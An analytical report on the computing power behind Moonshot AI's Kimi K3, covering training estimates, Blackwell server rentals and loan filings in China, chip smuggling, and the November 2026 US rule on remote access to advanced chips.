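The estimate for splitting K3's layers between sites uses five sets of numbers because later layers can read the output of earlier blocks of layers, not just the output of the layer before them. If the split comes halfway through the model, the second site needs the original input and the outputs of four blocks.

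Dividing the experts between sites would create more than a hundred times as much traffic as dividing the copies. Engineers could reduce this by sending each token across once instead of once per expert, but there would still be more than ten times as much traffic as from dividing the copies. Delays would also add up, because a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and each batch would have to cross the link hundreds of times.

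So Moonshot would have had to keep each layer's experts within one site and divide the copies or layers between sites. A step of this size would take about five seconds to calculate on 20,000 H200s. A single 400-gigabit link would need almost two minutes to send 5.6 terabytes, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. About 24 links could keep up if the software sent nearly all the data while the chips were calculating. With a quarter as many chips, each step would take four times as long, so about six links would be enough.

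The sites can also exchange corrections less often, using methods in which each site trains alone for many steps before combining its results with the others'. Exchanging once every hundred steps would cut the traffic between copies by 99 per cent, but the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

Moonshot designed parts of K3 to limit traffic within a single cluster. Chen and colleagues explain that halving the data sent to each expert let K3 use 16 experts per token, up from K2's eight, without increasing traffic. Chips also store the block outputs they have already received, so other chips send only new ones. With this and other measures, letting layers read earlier blocks adds about 4 per cent overhead to pipeline training.

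Busy experts can also hold up the whole cluster, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Moonshot's MoonEP software copies some experts onto other chips so that every chip processes exactly the same number of tokens. Neurohive reports that Moonshot proved a limited number of copies is always enough to achieve this.

These techniques make training across sites more practical, but they are just as useful in one building. Neurohive's summary mentions no link between data centres, even though Moonshot devoted much of its report to infrastructure. The claim is technically plausible, but it relies on The Information's unnamed sources.

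### How much computing 20,000 H200s could do

Bloomberg's figure makes it possible to check whether the Alibaba cluster could have trained K3 without any Blackwell chips. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, roughly the same as the H100, for which *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives 990 trillion. If 20,000 chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, they would perform

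20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Both the 40 per cent and the 90 days are assumptions.

The formula used earlier for Meituan's LongCat puts the compute needed to train K3 at 6 × 104 billion active parameters × the number of training tokens. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of tokens, so we can only estimate a range.

| Assumed training text | Operations needed | Time on 20,000 H200s |
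|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, the same as K2 | About 1 × 10²⁵ | 14 days |
| 35 trillion, Cunningham's assumption | About 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 32 days |
| 50 trillion, about the same ratio of text to active parameters as K2 | About 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 days |
| 100 trillion | About 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 90 days |

Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, meaning that K3's design needs about 40% as much computation to reach the same error on test text. This doesn't narrow the range above, because it doesn't show how much computation Moonshot used. According to Neurohive, Moonshot also readjusted the ratio of training text to parameters for K3, so K2's ratio is only a rough guide.

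On any of these assumptions, the Alibaba cluster could have completed K3's main pre-training run in three months or less. The result would be similar if the chips were H800s, which have about the same arithmetic speed but slower links. But H20s are about one-sixth as powerful, so a run on 35 trillion tokens would take more than six months on them.

The two Chinese firms would have needed about 8,000 B300s between them, or around 1,000 eight-chip servers, to match the raw computing power of the 20,000 H200s in Alibaba's reported cluster. A smaller number could still have made a useful contribution.

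If the main run accounted for a fifth of the computing used to develop K3, as Cunningham assumes for models of this kind, all of K3's development on 35 trillion tokens would have required about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. That would occupy the Alibaba cluster for more than five months, not counting any other models Moonshot was training. Moonshot could therefore have had a use for Blackwell chips even if it did K3's main run entirely on Alibaba's cluster.

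## How Blackwell servers are sold, financed and rented inside China

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on loan documents that described Moonshot as renting Blackwell servers in mainland China. The documents date from after the release of Kimi K3, so they don't prove how the company trained it. But they identify a chip, an owner, a lender and a city, whereas most of what is known about K3's training comes from unnamed people.

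### The Qingyang deal

Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, summarises Bloomberg's report of 10 November. The documents cover 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, made by the American company Super Micro. The servers stand in the western city of Qingyang, one of China's national computing hubs. The deal had several steps:

1. A company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, including the Chinese spirit Maotai, sold the servers. It had recently moved into AI, and the documents do not show where it got them.
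2. Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, bought them.
3. Beijing Zhongguancun Bank lent Lingmeixin 200 million yuan (about $30 million) for the purchase.
4. As security for the loan, Lingmeixin pledged the servers and its contract to rent them to Moonshot.

Lingmeixin and the bank signed two financing contracts on 4 August, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews' *กำแพงชิปสหรัฐ ‘มีรอยรั่ว’* (2026).

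Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US licence to export the servers. This is unlikely, because the US government refuses licences for the B300 by default.

The rental contract would have reassured the bank. A drone distributor has no obvious way to earn money from AI servers, but a contract with one of China's best-known AI companies should bring in a regular income. The servers were also good collateral at the time because their price was rising quickly.

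Renting suits the AI company too. Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* reported that Chinese technology companies were turning to rentals, partly because many did not want to own restricted hardware. Moonshot may have a particular reason to avoid owning it, because it plans to list in Hong Kong early in 2027 and investors would ask about any banned chips among its assets.

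### Moonshot's denial and the missing name

Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin and had neither taken part in the financing nor approved it. Nvidia said the companies in the deal were not its customers and received no support from it. Super Micro said it did no business with them and followed US export rules.

The two manufacturers' replies are compatible with the documents, because a server can be resold several times. Moonshot's reply conflicts with the documents, because the bank accepted a contract between Lingmeixin and Moonshot as security.

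Lingmeixin may have invented or exaggerated the contract to get its loan. Or Moonshot may have rented the servers through another company. It could then truthfully deny any relationship with the owner, although the documents would be wrong about who signed the contract. The denial could also be false. The White House had already accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and the company was preparing to go public, so it had good reason to distance itself from the deal.

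After Bloomberg asked for comment on 3 November, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records in the official database. It is unclear from the published summaries who removed it or why. The timing suggests that someone who could change the records was reacting to Bloomberg's questions. The removal doesn't show whether the original entry was true, because a lender might have taken the name out either to correct an honest mistake or to protect Moonshot.

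### What the 432 million yuan covers

The documents give a value of 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or 13.5 million yuan for each of the 32 servers. Stan describes this as the value of the rental, and bangkokbiznews as the value of the servers.

If that figure is the value of the servers, the bank lent just under half of it, and Lingmeixin had to find the other 232 million yuan elsewhere. The price would fit the market, falling between the roughly 7 million yuan that a B300 server cost in the spring and the more than 20 million that sellers were asking for Blackwell servers by late October.

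If the 13.5 million yuan is the total rent for one server, the figures also make sense. The loan comes to 6.25 million yuan per server, which would have paid for most of a server at the spring price. Particle.news reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month, and at that rate the total would reach 13.5 million yuan in just under six years. Over a five-year contract, the rent would be 225,000 yuan a month. Neither account gives the length of the contract, so 13.5 million yuan is not a reliable purchase price for a B300 server.

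Bloomberg estimated that the deal cost about 350 per cent more than the going rate in the United States, or about 4.5 times as much. That implies an American rate of about $450,000 per server.

### What 256 chips could do

At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers hold 256 B300s. Alibaba reportedly supplied Moonshot with about 20,000 Nvidia chips, nearly 80 times as many. A B300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H200 in the same time, so the Qingyang servers are equivalent to roughly 640 H200s. If K3's main training run would take 32 days on 20,000 H200s, it would take about 1,000 days on the Qingyang servers.

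The deal also came too late to have supplied the chips for K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, and Lingmeixin and the bank signed their contracts 19 days later, in August. Moonshot is unlikely to have rented these servers from Lingmeixin earlier, because Lingmeixin took the loan to buy them.

The servers would still be useful to Moonshot. One B300 server has enough memory to run K3, so 32 of them could run 32 copies for users. The servers could also generate trial answers for reinforcement learning, or train small models to test ideas for a successor to K3.

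The deal lends some support to The Information's account, relayed by Tom's Hardware, of eight-chip Blackwell servers in two Chinese firms' data centres. The Qingyang documents describe the same kind of hardware and a similar arrangement, in which another Chinese company owns the servers. If the documents are accurate, Moonshot was able to rent Blackwell chips inside China by August, but they don't show that it had done so before K3's launch.

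### What an entry in the credit registry proves

China's central bank runs a credit registry that tracks equipment used to secure loans and other financing. Reuters examined dozens of the registry's filings for *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). The summaries of Bloomberg's reports mention financing documents that companies filed with Chinese regulators. They don't name the registry, but the documents may come from it.

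Such a registry protects lenders from one another. If a company borrows against 32 servers and then offers the same servers to a second bank, that bank can search the registry and find the first lender's claim. Lenders have a reason to describe the equipment precisely, because a vague entry might not protect their claim in a dispute.

Registries of this kind usually record what the lender and the borrower declare without inspecting the equipment, and a borrower may exaggerate to get a larger loan. An entry is therefore good evidence that two companies made a financing deal and described the equipment in a certain way, but weaker evidence that the equipment exists, matches its description and is at the stated address.

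An entry doesn't show who imported the foreign chips, whether that company declared them to customs, or whether anyone had an American licence. Even if it names a future tenant, that doesn't prove the tenant ever used the servers.

The values in different entries can't safely be added together either. China Money Network points out that they cover property under financing arrangements, and don't necessarily represent new spending or separate purchases. If a company refinances its servers, the total could count the same servers twice.

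### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta data centre in Shanghai. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes the loan filings behind the report.

One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The documents, submitted in November, included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg looked it up in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to identify the first buyer, citing company policy, and said it complied with all applicable laws.

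The serial number makes this evidence stronger than the documents on the Qingyang servers, because it shows that Shuoyao described a real product, not just a type of product. It doesn't prove that the rack is in Shanghai, since a borrower could copy the number of a rack elsewhere. But a bank would probably want to check before lending $14 million against a single machine. How the rack got to China is unknown.

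The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server at the same site with GB200 chips, which are also from the Blackwell generation. It did so in late 2025 to borrow 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a city government agency. Kezhan also declared 32 H200 servers.

In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips. The accusation is plausible, since the Shanghai filing suggests that at least one GB300 rack reached the mainland. But no report links Moonshot to this rack or to the data centre.

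### Megaspeed and the companies around the site

The Shanghai site drew attention because of its links to Alice Huang, who in 2023 founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

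US authorities have investigated whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia technology, and the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to his 11-day resignation in November.

Alice Huang is connected to the data centre through relatives and related companies. The gaming company Century Huatong developed the $6.3 billion complex. Corporate records link Century Huatong and two similarly named companies, Century Longteng and Century Litong, to Huang's sister and husband. Century Huatong also owns part of 7Road Holdings, another gaming company. A former overseas subsidiary of 7Road took the name Megaspeed in 2023, according to China Money Network.

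These links show that the same circle of people and companies was involved in both Megaspeed and the Shanghai site, but not that Megaspeed supplied any of the hardware there. Shuoyao said its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

### What Reuters found in the filings

Reuters counted up to 764 AI servers and modules, worth $270 million, in filings by companies linked to Alice Huang. Century Litong, which rents out servers and is one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners, obtained up to 512 of them through five leases between May and December 2024. Four of the leases placed the equipment at the Shanghai site. Under these leases, the financing company pays for the servers and Century Litong repays it over time.

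The other 252 were computing modules that Wuhu Century Longteng pledged to Ping An Bank for a $70 million loan in April 2026. Alice Huang's sister had controlled the company until early 2026. The documents do not give the modules' location.

| Borrower | Equipment in the filing | Location | Source of finance | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingmeixin | 32 servers with B300 chips | Qingyang | Beijing Zhongguancun Bank | 200 million yuan loan, August 2026 |
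| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 rack | Shanghai | Shanghai Innovation Bank | 96 million yuan loan, filed November 2026 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | A GB200 server; 32 servers with H200 chips | Shanghai | Leasing firm owned by a city agency | 90 million yuan loan, late 2025 |
| Century Litong | Up to 512 servers | Mostly Shanghai | Several leases, one from an arm of AVIC | Servers valued at 1.42 billion yuan, 2024 |
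| Wuhu Century Longteng | 252 computing modules | Not given | Ping An Bank | $70 million loan, April 2026 |

The records that Reuters reviewed do not establish that any of the equipment contained chips barred from China, or when and how it entered the country, but one filing offers a clue. It lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, with a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 can each do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 1,024 of them would reach about 1,013 petaflops. The filing's figure is either a rough total or the speed of one chip with the wrong unit. The H20 is far too slow to match it.

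The 128 servers therefore probably held full-speed Hopper chips. That would not prove a breach of US rules. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, and the lease may cover servers that Century Litong or its suppliers already had.

An inventory of the Shanghai site also lists more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 networking cards. Hopper servers often have one per accelerator. At that ratio, there would be enough cards for about 1,250 servers, more than twice as many as the leases cover. Some of the cards may be spares or belong to other kinds of machine.

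Tencent owns about 10 per cent of Century Huatong, and in 2020 it announced a partnership with the local district government to develop the centre. A spokesperson told Reuters that Tencent had never owned or operated the project and had no commercial relationship with Megaspeed. The records do not establish that Tencent bought, rented or operated any of the servers.

Some of the money came from firms with ties to the state. The leasing arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers for Century Litong, and a firm owned by a Shanghai government agency lent to Kezhan. Kezhan's lender had a description of the Nvidia hardware, but that isn't the same as permission from the officials who decide on chip imports.

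Aperia Cloud Services, Nvidia's partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips that Chinese filings later linked to a Shanghai AI firm, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). The article summarises a Bloomberg report based on the filings and one person familiar with the purchase.

### What the servers cost

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. Both figures come from one person who spoke to Reuters, whose story AsiaOne carried. Buyers may have paid less than these asking prices.

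| Date | Server | Price in mainland China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H200 | About 2 million yuan | Implied by the later price |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 3.5 million yuan | Implied by the later price |
| Spring 2026 | B300 | Nearly 7 million yuan | Industry sources, Particle.news |
| August 2026 | B300, Qingyang | 13.5 million yuan | Loan documents; may be the rent |
| End of October 2026 | H200 | More than 6 million yuan | One person, Reuters |
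| End of October 2026 | Blackwell, model not given | More than 20 million yuan | One person, Reuters |

Particle.news attributed the rise in B300 prices up to the spring to a squeeze on the unofficial market after prosecutors brought a case against a Super Micro co-founder in March. It also mentioned uncertainty over whether companies would be able to import the H200.

These prices don't include support from Nvidia, which says it will not service or support unlawfully diverted systems. The lack of support matters most in a large training run. A company that rents servers can leave repairs to the owner, who has to find parts and engineers elsewhere.

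### Which government makes the chips scarce

American export limits cannot explain most of the premium on the H200. Eight chips cost about 1.4 million yuan at Nvidia's reported price of $27,000 each. A complete server costs more than its chips, but mainland sellers were asking over four times the chips' price. Washington had by then licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s for Chinese buyers, and about 600,000 were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

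The price also tripled in the year the United States began to allow sales. If American rules had been the main obstacle, allowing sales should have made the chip cheaper in China. Fast-growing demand for AI probably explains part of the rise, but Beijing's refusal to let in the chips from Hong Kong must explain much of it.

American restrictions on Blackwell chips matter more than China's own. No Chinese company can expect a licence to import the chips, so any supply has to come from hardware diverted from lawful sales elsewhere. Sellers charge more because they risk prosecution or losing the goods. Chinese customs checks may raise the price further, though nobody has published figures on seizures.

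Each government's limits also affect the price of the chips the other restricts. A company that cannot get H200s may try to buy or rent Blackwell chips instead. At late October prices, computing power cost about a third more on a B300 server than on an H200 server, if the 20 million yuan price was for a B300 server. This is a small difference for much newer hardware, and it suggests that buyers treat the two as substitutes. Beijing's limits on H200s, which Washington allows, therefore probably make it more profitable to smuggle the Blackwell chips that Washington bans. If Beijing let in the H200s from Hong Kong, enough for 75,000 servers, the price of Blackwell servers would probably fall too.

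### How many chips smugglers have brought in

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China. Stan and bangkokbiznews both report this figure without explaining how the firm reached it or which years it covers. The estimate seems to include older chips as well as Blackwell.

The Financial Times' figure of at least $1 billion in three months of 2025 can be roughly compared with SemiAnalysis's total of 200,000 chips. A B300 server cost about 3.5 million yuan, or half a million dollars, late that year, so $1 billion would buy 2,000 servers with 16,000 chips. That pace would bring in 64,000 chips a year and take about three years to reach 200,000. SemiAnalysis's total is possible, since the newspaper's figure is a minimum and Hopper chips were cheaper, but the comparison is too rough to confirm it.

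Accounts of individual companies are also uncertain. In December 2025, The Information cited six unnamed people in reporting that DeepSeek had obtained "several thousand" Blackwell chips and was using them to develop its next model. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about the smuggling operation described in the report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The company added that "such smuggling seems far-fetched" but that it would pursue any tip.

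Nvidia objected to the account of how the servers had moved, but in the statement Tom's Hardware printed, it did not address whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. In its reply about Qingyang, it likewise denied only a relationship with the companies, not the presence of the servers. Nvidia knows more than outsiders about its direct customers, but it also has an interest in low estimates of smuggling, because evidence that it is widespread strengthens the case for tighter controls on Nvidia's sales.

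The filings from Qingyang and Shanghai identify only a few hundred Blackwell chips: 256 B300s, the 72 in the GB300 rack and those in one GB200 server. This is a tiny fraction of SemiAnalysis's estimate, but the count includes only hardware that journalists have found and that owners have borrowed against, since a company that paid cash for its servers would have had no loan to register.

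## Renting Nvidia chips outside China

The Blackwell servers in Qingyang and Shanghai had to be brought across China's border. A Chinese developer can avoid this by renting chips that stay in another country. Until November 2026, US rules mostly allowed such rentals, which made them the main legal way for a company like Moonshot to use Blackwell chips in large numbers.

### How a company in Beijing trains a model in Malaysia

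A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, buys Nvidia servers, often with borrowed money, and installs them in a local data centre. A Chinese developer rents the servers and copies its training text and software to them over a network. Its engineers start and monitor the training run from Beijing, then copy the finished model to China, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

The amount of data to transfer is manageable. Cunningham assumes K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens of text, which would take up about 140 terabytes at four bytes per token. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that in about 31 hours, and K3's finished weights, at 1.4 terabytes, in less than 20 minutes. The much heavier traffic between chips stays inside the data centre, so it hardly matters that the engineers are thousands of kilometres away.

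*AI: Threading the US/China Needle* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

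### Why Beijing's import limits do not reach these chips

Chinese customs can only stop goods that arrive at the mainland border, so neither the orders against the H200 nor the list of banned goods affects a server in Malaysia. The guidance for state-funded data centres covers projects in China. The Cyberspace Administration's instructions in 2025 were about buying and testing particular chips. There is no report that officials told companies to stop renting Nvidia chips abroad, though they could at any time.

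Beijing has publicly defended renting Nvidia chips abroad. When Washington restricted the practice in November, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The government therefore probably does not regard foreign rental as a way of evading its own policy.

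Other Chinese rules do apply, mainly to the data. Under regulations that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2024, a company needs a security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. It also needs one to export personal information about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. A developer that wanted to train on its Chinese users' conversations could easily exceed those limits. It could stay under them by pre-training abroad on other text and using the conversations only for later training in China.

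The Next Web reported in October, citing state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had been cleared to take AI models abroad, which suggests that companies also need some kind of permission from Beijing to do so. None of these rules depends on whose chips are in the foreign data centre.

### Why US rules largely allowed it

American export controls were written to cover the transfer of items such as chips and software. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A customer could therefore run programs on a restricted chip as long as the chip stayed where it was.

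Whether an arrangement was legal depended mostly on who received the chips. A Malaysian company could receive B300s and rent them to Moonshot, but the US government would probably have refused to let a Moonshot subsidiary in Malaysia receive the same chips.

Parekh argues that the US government had largely chosen this system, and for good reasons. Renting kept Chinese developers paying for American technology, while the hardware stayed in countries where Washington had more influence. But the developers could still train models on that hardware and take them home.

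Some past deals may still cause legal trouble. *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies.

### Moonshot looks to Europe and Indonesia

Apart from Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used servers in Thailand, the reports about its options abroad concern the months after K3. On 6 November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

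Moonshot also had a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It dropped the deal the week Washington announced its new rule, according to two sources cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

The prices in the Qingyang documents give a rough idea of what $150 million could have bought. Moonshot's supposed contract there was worth about $2 million per B300 server, while Bloomberg's comparison implied an American rate of about $450,000. For a contract of similar length, $150 million would have covered about 74 servers at the Qingyang price or 330 at the American one. The higher number is probably closer, because an Indonesian cloud company could still buy Blackwell chips legally and had no smuggling premium to pass on. Those 330 servers would contain more than 2,600 chips, with about a third of the computing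 power of the cluster that Alibaba reportedly supplied for K3.

That would have been a useful addition for a company already looking for chips to train K4. Because of the difference in price, the same budget may buy less than a quarter as many chips if Moonshot has to replace foreign ones with Blackwell servers inside China.

### From an inquiry to a rule

The US government first responded to K3 by investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced American AI chips. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the formal investigation in the week after the launch, The Information reported. An administration official said that discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary. The Commerce Department uses this list to restrict named foreign companies' access to American technology.

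Listing Moonshot would have affected one company and left cloud rental outside the export rules. Officials were also preparing a broader measure. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported in August that the administration might share a draft with industry as early as September.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the government's export-control powers to the use of controlled chips over a network. The House of Representatives had passed it by 12 November, when the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that it or something similar would move forward. In early December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill among legislation "on the way".

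The administration acted first. *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports that two people told The Information in mid-November that the Commerce Department was finishing its remote access rule. The department released it on 16 November, days after Jensen Huang's resignation drew attention to Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the bureau, unusually, said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text.

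### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts that affect renting chips abroad.

| | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | Five countries with a high risk of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
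| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that gives such companies a "significant volume" of computing power | Supplying advanced chips to any buyer |
| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the required reports are filed |
| Deadline for existing business | 17 February 2027 | Shipments already on their way on 19 November may qualify to finish by 21 December 2026 |

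The first part also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. Coverage depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so Moonshot could not avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary.

The US rule on remote access still attaches the licence requirement to the supply of chips, but whether a seller needs a licence also depends on the data centre's future customers. The seller needs one if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve Chinese companies above the threshold, and it has to investigate its customers and their owners. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

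The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. A data centre that already served Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

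The bureau will review applications case by case. This is less strict than the presumption of denial for shipping Blackwell chips to China, so the bureau could approve some rentals. The number it approves will matter a great deal. The bureau had little time to explain the process before the 90 days began.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the bureau also uses in its H200 rule. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. A B300 scores about 54,000, based on the speeds given earlier, so about 220 would be enough. That is 28 eight-chip servers, fewer than the 32 that Lingmeixin reportedly bought for Qingyang.

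A developer could not train a model like K3 below this limit in a reasonable time. The main training run, estimated earlier at 32 days on 20,000 H200s, would take about 840 days on 760. Both estimates for the Indonesian deal are also well above the limit. None of the five named countries is in Europe, but the worldwide part of the rule would still require a European neocloud to get a licence for a deal of that size.

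Splitting the work among several sites would not help much, because the bureau adds up the computing power of "linked data centres". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Sites sharing a training run would almost certainly count as linked.

Inference is easier to divide between sites than training, so a Chinese company might be able to serve some foreign users from small, separate sites. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so a foreign company can also run the model for its own customers without renting computing power to Moonshot. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run more of their inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

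### Nvidia's own limits

Nvidia began restricting rentals before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in early November that the company was requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) linked the limit to a wider shortage, because Chinese companies were also struggling to buy the weaker cards that US rules allow.

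Nvidia's limit was much looser than the government's. A provider with 10,000 B300s could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese companies and still met the 51 per cent requirement, if all its customers paid similar prices. That would be more than 20 times the threshold in the November rule. Nvidia's limit would mainly have hurt providers that relied on one or two large Chinese customers.

After the rule took effect, Nvidia went further and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Three people said Dell and Super Micro had told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would block their orders. It was unclear how long the halt would last. An executive at a cloud provider told the newspaper that "no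 one knows how to apply for this licence".

The halt affects local customers as well as Chinese ones, and it has made lenders cautious. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, but some of its lenders held back about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance could abandon the deal. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may return if the bureau starts issuing licences.

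Some of the chips may still end up in China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s had gone on sale after the announcement, a surge that a business called GPU Mart attributed to the rule. A data-centre owner who loses a Chinese tenant is left with expensive chips and perhaps a loan to repay, and buyers in mainland China were offering several times the normal price. If owners sell to them through intermediaries, the rule will have replaced some legal rentals with smuggling.

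### What it costs Beijing to keep refusing the H200

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned a day later that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

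Chinese AI developers had been able to cope with Beijing's import limits partly because they could rent better chips abroad. A developer that could not bring H200s into China could train on Blackwells in Johor, Malaysia, while mainland data centres bought from Huawei. Beijing could therefore protect domestic chipmakers without depriving its best laboratories of Nvidia hardware. This also suited Nvidia, which could still make sales in Malaysia from Chinese demand that the import limits blocked.

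If foreign rental would have supplied a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, as the Institute for Progress estimates, China would have to increase the other two-thirds by half to replace all of that. Huawei is unlikely to supply that increase soon, because it already cannot meet domestic demand and is short of high-bandwidth memory.

The quickest remedy would be for Beijing to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Keeping them out now hurts Chinese developers more than it did before November, and it will hurt them even more after 17 February, when data centres abroad will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers. Officials may still conclude that a country whose developers can lose their chips within 90 days should depend less on Nvidia. Lau similarly said that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run.

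Beijing has so far directed its public response only at Washington. On 17 November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither statement mentioned China's own limits on Nvidia chips or offered developers more H200s.

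## Whether Moonshot broke China's import rules

No published report shows that Moonshot broke a Chinese import rule. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company had "circumvented" Chinese import controls, mainly because it had used Blackwell chips in two other Chinese companies' data centres. Chinese law treats buying such chips and renting them differently, and most of what Moonshot reportedly did was renting. Tom's Hardware noted that US law made this distinction but did not discuss whether Chinese law does too.

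### Importing, buying and renting

Importing a chip means bringing it across the mainland's customs border. The importer, whom the Customs Law calls the consignee, has to declare the goods accurately and pay any duties. A company that buys a chip already in China owns it but does not deal with customs. A company that rents computing time does not own the chip, and a chip in Thailand has not entered China.

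China's main statute on imports is the Foreign Trade Law, the current version of which has been in force since 1 March 2026. Article 16 lets companies import goods freely unless a law or an administrative regulation provides otherwise (Wei, 2025, *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)*).

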